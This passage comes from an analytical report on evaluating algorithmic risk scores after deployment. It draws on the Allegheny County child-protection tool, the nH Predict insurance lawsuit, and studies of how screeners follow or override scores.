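Selective labels can produce the opposite illusion. Suppose that screeners in the invented county follow the tool exactly, investigating all 250 flagged reports and none of the other 750. The tool will then have flagged every child whom the county removes after an investigation, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The same would be true of a tool that flagged reports at random.

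Allegheny avoided this extreme in its first year with the tool because the county still screened in more than a quarter of reports at every score, so some outcomes were available even for low-scoring reports. The later default of screening out low-scoring reports has probably made such outcomes scarcer and the tool's misses harder to count.

### Harmful predictions that confirm themselves

A tool can also do harm while its accuracy holds steady or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to spare some patients with terminal cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves treatment for patients with a good prognosis, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing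 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When they all receive radiotherapy, 70 of those with slow tumours and 50 of those with fast ones survive for six months. After launch, patients with fast tumours go untreated, and only 30 of them survive. A test would then find that the model's AUC had risen from 0.60 to 0.70, because survival now differs more between the two groups, even though 20 more patients had died within six months.

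van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this can happen in a simplified setting. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Within that setting, the effect of the new policy depends on how the hospital uses the prediction:

| Who receives treatment under the tool | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
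|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

An early-warning system most resembles the bottom row, in which a falling AUC is a good sign. The match is loose because doctors on a real ward were already treating some of the patients before the tool arrived. The researchers recommend the table only for looking back at a tool that an organisation introduced without a proper evaluation, not for routinely judging new tools.

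They also proved that if a model is well calibrated before launch and remains so afterwards, its use has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. If the model had improved outcomes, its original predictions would have become too pessimistic. Perfectly stable calibration in a monitoring report may therefore mean that the tool is not affecting outcomes.

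This matters for research on performative prediction, where researchers often look for models that predict well on the data their own use creates. The radiotherapy model would pass that test. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) calls on researchers to investigate and manage such effects. To manage them, an organisation using a tool has to start with what happens to people, not with the accuracy of the predictions.

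### What to record after launch

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend watching treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. Simple comparisons of the periods before and after launch can mislead, because other things change at the same time, as the law on reporting abuse did in Pennsylvania. They consider the best evidence to be a trial that gives a random selection of doctors or teams access to the tool and then compares the outcomes of their patients. Even without a trial, an organisation can keep better evaluation possible if it records the following from the first day:

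- **The prediction as it was made.** Keep the score, the model version, the threshold and the input values at that moment, along with whether anyone saw the score. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that data fields and working practices change over time, and Allegheny's managers receive monthly reports on them.
- **The worker's own judgement beforehand.** The ratings that Allegheny's screeners enter before they see the score capture some of what the caller said, which makes the exchangeability assumption more believable.
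- **The action that followed.** Record who decided, when and for what reason. For a treatment, van Geloven and colleagues also ask for the times at which it started and stopped, since a doctor may order something that the patient never receives.
- **Outcomes for everyone who received a score.** Follow people for the same length of time whether or not the organisation acted, and include at least one outcome that does not depend on its own decision.
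- **Who had access to the tool.** A staggered introduction or a technical failure can create a useful comparison, but only if the organisation knows which teams were working without the score and when.

Existing records cannot show outcomes that no one could observe. If staff always close low-scoring reports, the county will have to investigate a few of them to learn how many children the tool misses. Choosing those reports at random would give the clearest answer, but it would also send investigators to families only because their reports were drawn. A hospital can check its unflagged patients with less burden, for example by having a doctor review a small random sample each week.

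## Finding uses the tool was not built for

An organisation can record every score and outcome and still use a tool for a purpose nobody tested. To find such uses, someone has to compare the written statement of intended use with what people do with the score. Practice can differ from the statement in four ways: the organisation may apply the score to another decision, score a different population, pass the score to another user, or let a score meant as information trigger an action.

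### Comparing the statement with practice

Contracts and policies set out how a tool should be used, though the labels in them can mislead. Allegheny County at first called reports with scores of 18 or more "mandatory screen-ins", but Chouldechova and colleagues explain that hotline supervisors could override them. Promises to the people affected, such as an insurer's statement to its members about who decides their claims, also show how the tool should be used.

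Screen designs show what a worker sees when making a decision, which an agency's description of the tool may leave out. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as guidance, but when a report has a high-risk or low-risk label, the software fills in the matching decision before the worker chooses.

Usage logs show who opened a score, when, and what happened next. If staff usually open it after recording their decision, it cannot be informing that decision. An evaluator should also search for the score in places where the statement gives no reason to expect it, such as court reports, staff appraisals or budget plans.

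Interviews can reveal unintended uses that are hard to spot in logs. Some Allegheny screeners reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculated the score, according to interview research that the county summarises. These reruns would look like ordinary requests in a log.

### Another decision

The original example comes from the criminal courts, where some judges use scores for the risk of reoffending to help set sentence lengths. Erin Collins criticised this practice in *Punishing Risk* (2018). According to Suresh and Guttag's summary of her article, one harm is that the practice justifies longer imprisonment on the basis of personal characteristics.

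Her objection applies even to a perfectly accurate tool. Suppose a tool predicts without error who will be arrested again within two years of release. A judge choosing between a two-year and a five-year sentence needs to know whether the longer sentence would affect the person's chance of being arrested again. The prediction contains no information about this, because the test measured outcomes under one action, release, and the judge is choosing between two others.

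Even if the predicted outcome stays relevant, a new decision usually needs a new threshold. Let *p* be a person's predicted risk, *B* the benefit of acting if the person would have the outcome, and *C* the harm of acting if the person would not. Acting does more good than harm on average if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if they are equal. A tool that reliably separates people with a 5% risk from people with a 20% risk works well for the first decision but is useless for the second, because nobody it scores comes near 50%. Its AUC is the same in both cases.

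During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had to plan for a shortage of ventilators. Many American plans ranked patients partly by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. A higher score meant a lower priority. Jean-Louis Vincent and colleagues introduced the score in 1996 to describe how complications develop in critically ill patients, not to predict who would die.

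A score can describe a patient's complications well and still predict poorly who would survive on a ventilator. Using the score for a new decision can also reverse the effect of an error. On an ordinary ward, a patient whose score is too high may get closer attention, but under a rationing plan the same patient can be denied a ventilator.

Child-protection agencies may be tempted to use a risk score to allocate services. In 2014, Allegheny County asked for proposals for tools that would improve service decisions and direct resources to its most vulnerable clients. By mid-2015, it had settled on call screening as the most promising, ethical and practical use. The developers later warned that their models might be inadequate for deciding on services, a use close to what the county had first requested.

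In an invented example, children in families like A have a 40% chance of removal, which a parenting programme would cut to 38%. In families like B, the programme would cut the chance from 20% to 8%. The score ranks A first, but a place on the programme would prevent six times as many removals in families like B. Testing how well the score predicts removal would not reveal this, because the test compares families with one another, not each family with and without help.

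### The Washington model in other hands

The Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) has spread beyond its original population and users. It is a form on which a caseworker investigating a family rates a list of risk factors and scores overall risk from 0 (none) to 5 (high). According to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, more than 30 American states have adopted it, and developers have reworked it into more complex algorithms.

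A state that borrows the form adopts its assumptions about which facts signal danger. The same answer may indicate a different level of risk where laws and services differ, so the form needs a local test even if it is accurate in Washington. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that agencies have validated almost none of these manual risk tools locally. The county has an interest in making this criticism because it promotes its own statistical model as the better alternative, but a borrowing state could easily disprove it by publishing a local test.

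The use of WARM has also shifted. Its designers meant it to estimate the long-term chance that abuse or neglect would recur, but caseworkers concentrate on whether either is happening now. For example, if someone has sexually abused a child and the main carer has since acted to protect the child, a worker may mark high risk on the form but describe no continuing danger in the notes.

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared WARM ratings with caseworkers' written notes in 2,000 Washington cases. The form showed "no risk" for the relevant item in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 22.6% of cases where they described a lack of basic resources. Where the notes gave no sign that a child was unable to protect themselves, 45.4% of forms still rated that risk as moderate or higher. These percentages measure disagreement between the forms and the notes, not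 WARM's error rate, because the notes may be wrong or may date from another point in the investigation.

Such gaps do less harm while the caseworker is the only user, because the caseworker knows what is in the notes. Developers who train an algorithm on the ratings often have only the numbers. In the researchers' own model of overall risk, one of the strongest predictors was the rating for a parent's cooperation with the agency. Each extra point of risk on that item multiplied the odds of a higher-risk classification by about 1.5. But the item records how a parent responded to a caseworker, and a parent may respond badly to a bad caseworker. An algorithm trained on the form can't allow for that the way the person who filled it in can.

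Allegheny County does not show scores to investigators, because the ethicists Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill warned before the launch that doing so could cause confirmation bias. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might look harder for evidence that fitted the score. Staff also learned in training that a score is not evidence for the allegation in the current report. Nobody has tested the score for that use. The developers compared it with later removals, not with whether allegations were true.

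### A score that triggers an action

Chouldechova and colleagues write that nobody intended the Allegheny tool to replace human decisions. Yet the default for high-scoring reports has been to investigate since the tool's launch, and the share of cases with a default has grown. The first rule covered about 15% of cases. A later rule made closing the report the default for low scores. If each score still covers 5% of cases, up to 75% of cases now fall in a range with a default, although the conditions on children's ages exempt some of these.

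The AUC is little help in judging errors at the two thresholds that trigger these defaults. An evaluator first has to estimate how many endangered children's reports the county would close, and how many families it would investigate needlessly, if nobody overrode the defaults. The evaluator can then ask how often screeners and supervisors do override them, which has to be measured rather than inferred from the policy's wording.

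Defaults also change how much work each choice takes. When a score is only advisory, a screener has to make a decision either way. With a default, the screener can agree without effort but must involve a supervisor to disagree. A county that adds a default therefore changes how the tool is used, even if the model, the score and the official description stay the same.

### nH Predict and the end of insurance coverage

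A lawsuit in the United States depends on whether forecasts from a tool called nH Predict are being used as decisions. The tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance.

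In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an earlier investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

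UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as an aid that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. According to the memorandum, naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve coverage, but only its physicians, about 122 of them, can deny it, and they do so without relying on nH Predict.

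Even if all of this is true, the tool could affect coverage without any doctor having seen its output. According to the same filing, care coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still medically necessary, although they remain responsible for the schedule. A short projection might bring forward a review, which can lead to the end of coverage.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but allowed two contract claims to proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage. At a hearing on 1 September, the court let the company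 amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

The March order is also useful for working out how to find a change in a tool's purpose. The court required the company to produce documents about the tool's goals, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, the savings the company expected from managing this kind of care, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. The order covers documents from 2017 onward, starting before UnitedHealth used the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after. The court did not order the company to hand over the source code, which is reasonable for this question because the code can show how the tool makes a forecast but not what managers told staff to do with it.

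The statistics published so far cannot settle the dispute. The order cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Either the contractor or the tool could have caused the increase, since UnitedHealth adopted them together. Denial figures from rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals might help separate the two, because naviHealth also manages stays there and the company says it does not use nH Predict for them. If denials rose just as much in those facilities, naviHealth's other practices would be the more likely cause. The court excluded documents about those facilities as irrelevant to the contract claims.

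*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. The reversals cast doubt on naviHealth's denials, but not necessarily on nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says care coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023.

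A reversal rate is also not an error rate, because it covers only the denials that were appealed. Across all 19 insurers in the review, patients and their providers appealed only 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. About 17% of all denials are therefore known mistakes, and it is unknown how many of the 82% that nobody appealed were wrong. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, found a claim circulating online in September that the tool had a "90% error rate". Supporting that claim would require evidence other than a reversal rate.

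Even an excellent forecast would be a poor basis for limiting care. If nH Predict gave the exact median stay of similar patients, half of those patients would still stay longer. The forecast also reflects when earlier patients left, which is not always when they stopped needing care.

### The framing trap

Evaluators often miss changes in how a tool is used because they define the system too narrowly. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this the framing trap, which they define as failing to model the whole system in which a standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. A typical test covers a model's input data and predictions, but what happens to people depends on a larger system that includes whoever acts on those predictions.

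Their example is a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30% of Black defendants and 30% of White defendants, and the developer therefore promises equal treatment. If judges reject one in ten of these recommendations for Black defendants and one in three for White defendants, and detain nobody else, they detain 27% of Black defendants and 20% of White defendants, so the promise holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the court's decisions.

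Selbst and colleagues describe a related mistake, the portability trap, in which someone moves a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. They doubt that statistical methods for adapting a model can prevent this, because such methods represent a new setting only as a shift in the joint distribution of features and labels. Using the tool for a different decision may involve no such shift. The same defendants, with the same records and the same chance of rearrest, could pass through a bail hearing and then a sentencing hearing. P(*X*, *Y*) would be identical, so checks for covariate, label or concept shift would not detect the change.

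The purpose of the hearing differs. Punishment has at least seven recognised rationales, including retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation, and a risk score addresses mainly one of them, keeping dangerous people locked up. Selbst and colleagues worry that courts will give that rationale more weight simply because it comes with a number. They recommend that designers model at least one social element, such as the judges or the rules judges follow, but concede that nobody can model everything around a tool.

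### When reuse can be sound

A workable position is to accept reuse if the organisation tests the tool again for the new decision. The argument against reuse, taken to its limit, would require a new tool for every county and every decision. Few agencies could afford that, and the alternative may be an old checklist or unaided judgement, which can be worse.

California is a partial example. Researchers there received a grant in 2016 to develop a model like Allegheny's, but built it from California's own child-protection records and compared it with the checklist already in use. Of the 7% of children whom the model rated very high risk, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of a same-sized group that the checklist rated very high risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports this as support for such models. The result is good evidence that the method can rank children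 in another state, but it does not show whether hotline staff would make better decisions with the ranking.

A full test for a new decision needs more than a fresh AUC:

- a new statement of intended use, agreed before anyone sees the results
- cases that faced the new decision, with only the information available at that point; for sentencing, this means convicted people and not everyone who was arrested
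- outcomes under each action the decision-maker could choose, from a trial if the records cannot support a fair comparison
- a threshold based on the benefits and harms of the new action, with results for each group at that threshold
- a comparison with the way people make the decision now
- a trial run with the intended users, on the real screen, with any default or performance target in place.

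How much of this testing an organisation needs depends on what has changed. A county that adopts a tool for the same decision, with similar staff and rules, can concentrate on local cases and outcomes. A county that adds a default to an existing score may already have good data on prediction, but it still needs the trial run. If an organisation wants to use a score for a different decision and cannot find out what happens under the available actions, it cannot carry out the re-test, and it cannot use the result for the original task instead.

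## Measuring what child-protection workers do with a risk score

A risk score affects a family only through the decision someone makes after seeing it, so two counties can run the same model but investigate different families.

For a single report, let *d*₁ be the decision a worker makes with the score on the screen, and *d*₀ the decision the same worker would make without it, where 1 means investigate and 0 means close the report. Nobody can observe both. Averaged over many reports, the tool's effect on the investigation rate is

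P(*d*₁ = 1) − P(*d*₀ = 1).

Researchers have to estimate the second term from other families, such as those reported before the tool's launch or those picked at random to go without a score. The less those families resemble the ones the tool scored, the less reliable the estimate is. The same applies to later outcomes, such as injuries.

### Overrides in the logs

An agency's own logs are the easiest evidence to obtain. Allegheny's logs record which reports the tool marked as "mandatory screen-ins" and what staff then did. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed reports from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out those on which screeners had no choice. Staff investigated only 66% of the reports marked as mandatory and overrode the tool on the rest, although each override needed a supervisor's approval.

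This shows that workers did not blindly follow the tool, but it does not show whether their overrides were right, because the county didn't investigate those families at the time. It also reveals little about how much the tool influenced decisions. When the researchers calculated scores for reports from before the launch, they found that staff had already been investigating 58% of the cases that the tool would have marked. After the launch, staff investigated 71% of the cases that should have been marked. The tool therefore seems to have changed only about 13 decisions in every 100 such cases.

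The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as its staff can handle. Investigating more high-scoring families therefore meant investigating fewer families with low and moderate scores. An agency that counts only overrides of high scores will miss this decrease.

### When the tool showed wrong scores

The 66% and 71% figures cover slightly different cases because some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. A fault in the database queries turned some of the model's inputs into zeros. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and mostly made scores too low. Screeners did not know about it, but they could still look up the correct records. The fault created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have run on purpose.

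If workers had followed the score blindly, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues found large differences:

| What staff saw | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory screen-in" | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" | Those marked by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Those whose score was too low | Almost 60% |
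| Score of 11 to 15 | All others | About 30% |

The investigators, who did not see the scores, reached similar conclusions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Staff investigated more than half of the families mistakenly marked "mandatory", but nobody knows how many of them they would have investigated without the mark.

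The researchers' method of identifying wrong scores also has a weakness. They compared the displayed score with one calculated later, and some records had changed in the meantime, for instance because staff had named a different person as the alleged perpetrator. An investigation can reveal such facts, so the tool may appear to have underestimated the risk for some investigated families when its score was correct at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault.

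The "correct" score is also only the one the model should have produced, so it can still misstate a family's risk. Workers noticed broken inputs because they had the original records and the caller's account. They would have more trouble noticing that the records exaggerate the danger in some families, because they rely on those records too.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped, since many of the screeners had learned the job before the score was introduced. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this on reports from December 2016 to December 2019, comparing senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the score's launch, with junior screeners, who had started after the launch and handled at least 300. Given the same score and similar reports, the senior screeners sent more families for investigation. The junior screeners' decisions followed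 the score more closely.

The researchers found no evidence that senior screeners were better than junior ones at compensating for wrong scores. This is mildly reassuring, but both groups worked in the same office under the same supervisors, so the study cannot show how a hotline would work once all the senior staff had left. As staff turn over, a county's decisions may move closer to the score even if the model and the rules stay the same. An agency that measured overrides in the first year should therefore measure them again later.

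### What the tool would have done alone

Some critics feared that Allegheny County, to save money, might one day let the tool alone decide whether to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, simulated that policy with data from the tool's first two years. In the simulation, the investigation rate was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. The gap was 9 points in the decisions that workers actually made with the tool's help.

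The researchers also watched and interviewed screeners to find out how they had narrowed the gap. They found that screeners considered the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant. Discounting old records can reduce racial disparities if Black families have more of them, though the workers may not have been trying to do this.

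Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that this comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without human supervision. They are right that the 20-point gap is not an effect of the tool as the county uses it. The simulation compares *d*₁ with the tool's own decision and omits *d*₀, so it cannot show whether families would have been better off without the tool. The relevant comparison is with the gap before the launch, which Cheng and colleagues found was somewhat larger than 9 points.

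Cheng and colleagues call full automation hypothetical, but their result is still a useful measure of how much the county depends on its workers. If defaults cover more cases, or supervisors become less willing to override them, decisions will move towards those the tool would produce alone. The simulated gap also depends on the rule that turns scores into decisions, so a different threshold would change its size.

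In the same study, the tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, which were whether a child would be removed or reported again within two years. That comparison favours the tool, because the workers were not trying to predict those outcomes.

### Before and after the launch in Allegheny

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports from before and after August 2016, which brings in an estimate of *d*₀. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 on which screeners had a choice, about half of them involving a Black child. If *B* and *W* are the investigation rates for reports involving Black and White children, the change in the gap is

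(*B* − *W*) after the launch − (*B* − *W*) before it.

The gap was 10.9 percentage points before the launch and fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score and similar characteristics, it fell by 3.1 points from 6.4. It fell most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, most of which default to investigation, dropping by 6.0 points from 9.2.

This calculation attributes the whole change to the tool. For removals from home, the researchers could also use abuse reports as a comparison group, because the law requires these to be investigated whatever the score. A general change in how the county treats Black and White families should affect all reports, but the tool should affect only those that screeners can choose not to investigate.

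| Type of report | Change in the Black–White gap in removals within three months |
|---|---|
| Screeners have a choice | −1.8 points |
| The law requires an investigation | −0.1 points |
| Difference | −1.7 points |

The difference is about half the earlier 3.5-point gap. It is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to almost no change.

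A narrower gap can come from fewer investigations of Black families or more investigations of White ones. More investigations of White families seem to have played a large part here. The researchers counted reports that the county closed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months. Such cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving White children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The relative drop was twice as large for White children, which suggests that the tool mainly led the county to investigate more high-risk White families. That may have made children safer, but it did little for Black families who faced unnecessary investigations.

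Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and continue to work with it. They disclose this, along with interests in a data-analytics company. Their involvement makes independent work on the same launch more valuable, though it does not make the results wrong.

The county commissioned such a study from two Stanford researchers. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported in the year and a half from December 2016. They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose after the launch, but part of the gain then faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Accuracy may have fallen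 slightly for the reports the county closed.

The two studies' findings on consistency also differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners after the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among 11 screeners, though they warn that their sample was probably too small to detect one. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool had not significantly reduced or worsened racial disparities.

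Researchers disagree more seriously about what else changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in how the county screens reports. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several changes that accompanied it. Before the launch, for example, staff had to visit a household with a child under 7 before they could close the report. Afterwards, the rule applied only to households with a child under 4, but it also covered some additional groups of families. The comparison group cannot remove the effect of this change, because the change applied only to reports that staff could close. The change could explain the narrower racial gap only if it affected Black and White families differently, which is possible but unproven.

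Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and later partly returned, but among high-scoring reports it stayed lower. This pattern fits an effect of the default better than a general change in how workers think about risk. The evidence supports a modest narrowing of the gap in investigations, mainly where the default applies. The evidence on removals is weaker.

The county's human services department, in *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports an 83% reduction in the investigation gap for the highest-risk reports, compared with 65% in the 2026 article. Its 73% reduction in the removal gap covers only investigated reports, so it is not directly comparable with the article's 48%.

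### Morning teams and afternoon teams

Comparing families reported in the same months avoids many of the problems of comparing one year with another. This was possible in a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021, because a technical limitation meant the score could appear in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each child on each report.

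They found small effects. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the cases they accepted to a less formal assessment, which is easier on families. Decisions about high-risk reports did not change. The effects faded after the first months.

The finding for low-risk reports is fragile. In the raw figures, teams that used the tool investigated more low-risk families, and only the adjusted analysis shows them investigating fewer. Morning and afternoon meetings also dealt with different reports. Morning teams investigated 48% of theirs and afternoon teams 37%, and the shares of callers who were school staff, doctors or relatives differed too. These differences would not bias the comparison if they had been the same before the launch, but the researchers could not check this properly because they had no exact record of which meeting had handled each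 earlier report.

The study also shows why an agency should not simply compare cases in which staff used the score with cases in which they did not. Teams investigated 46% of the cases in which they used the score and 39% of the others. But they chose when to consult the score, so they may have turned to it for the more worrying reports. The researchers therefore compared meetings where the score was available with meetings where it was not, regardless of whether anyone looked at it.

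Vaithianathan, one of the two authors, develops tools of this kind. In this case the results do little to promote them.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Random assignment removes the need to argue that two groups of families are alike. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first appeared, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams could open a score from 1 to 20 for each child in one group, but the screen showed no score for children in the other.

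The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. The score predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It was based mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. Teams could ignore the score, and it came with no default, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions. There were about 166 injury admissions per 1,000 children without the score and about 34 fewer with it, a reduction of 21%. The 2025 version of the paper reported a 29% reduction. The newer estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more.

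The main result combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. This index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, which matters because the result is so close to the 5% limit. They tried several other methods, and the index fell with each, though the weakest result had *p* = 0.10. In a further check, children whose score was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to open it did about as well as children in the group without scores.

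Hospital records were necessary partly because only about 2% of the children were removed during the trial. A trial would need about 32,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.7%, even if no two children were siblings. By the same calculation, about 210 cases in each group would be enough to detect a rise in investigations from 58% to 71%, the change that followed the launch in Allegheny. An agency can therefore learn fairly quickly whether a score changes decisions, but it needs far more cases to learn whether children are safer.

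### Why workers did not simply follow the score

Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and they were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score. Therefore, more investigations of these children don't explain why there were fewer injuries.

Grimon and Mills give several reasons why this can be sensible. The current allegation often determines whether a team investigates, and state law may require an investigation of a child with no history or rule one out for a child with a long history. Many high-scoring children are already known to the agency. Of those with the highest score, 30% had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, so another might add little. Teams may also have weighed how much an investigation would help, which the score does not predict.

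Some evidence suggests that, within each range of scores, teams made better choices about which families to investigate when they could see the score. Investigators found an injured child in about 11% of the families they visited when the team could see the score, compared with 6% when it could not. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also suffered less harm later when the score was available, although that difference is significant only at the 10% level.

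It is less clear how the score could have improved these choices. Teams with the score wrote slightly more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The researchers suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current report. But the change in the notes was small. A model that predicted from a note's topics whether the team had seen a score reached an AUC of only about 0.55. A 21% fall in injuries is a large effect for such a small change in discussion, so a second trial is needed before other counties rely on an effect of that size.

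The evidence on race is weaker still, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar risk, a difference that almost disappeared when the score was used. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and a percentage for a group that small has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The margin is wider if some of the children are siblings, since one decision covers the whole household. The direction of the effect is encouraging, but its size could be very different in a county with more Black families.

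Grimon and Mills also simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without a score. The result agrees with the Allegheny simulation, although it comes from a different county and a model that uses fewer kinds of records. Vaithianathan's team also built this tool, and Grimon and Mills thank her and describe their trial as part of a wider programme she leads with Putnam-Hornstein.

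### What workers say when they see a score

None of these designs shows how a team reaches its decision. In Douglas County, also in Colorado, researchers recorded team meetings soon after the county introduced a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. Only some of the teams could see the score.

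Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the tool gave too much weight to the past or lacked information about the circumstances. They did not oppose the tool in principle. In all the transcripts, the researchers found only two decisions that a team changed because of a high score.

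These explanations are partly correct, since the tool does rely on past records. But a worker can use the same explanation to dismiss any unwelcome score, including a valid warning. The transcripts do not show which dismissals were mistakes, because they do not include later outcomes for the children.

The tool may have had an effect even though there were few reversals. A team that sees a score early in its discussion may ask different questions from the start, so it never makes a first decision that could be reversed. Still, Eiermann and colleagues offer the best explanation so far for why these tools often have small measured effects. If workers set aside both the middling scores and the ones they disagree with, few remaining scores could change a decision.

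### Evidence from many counties

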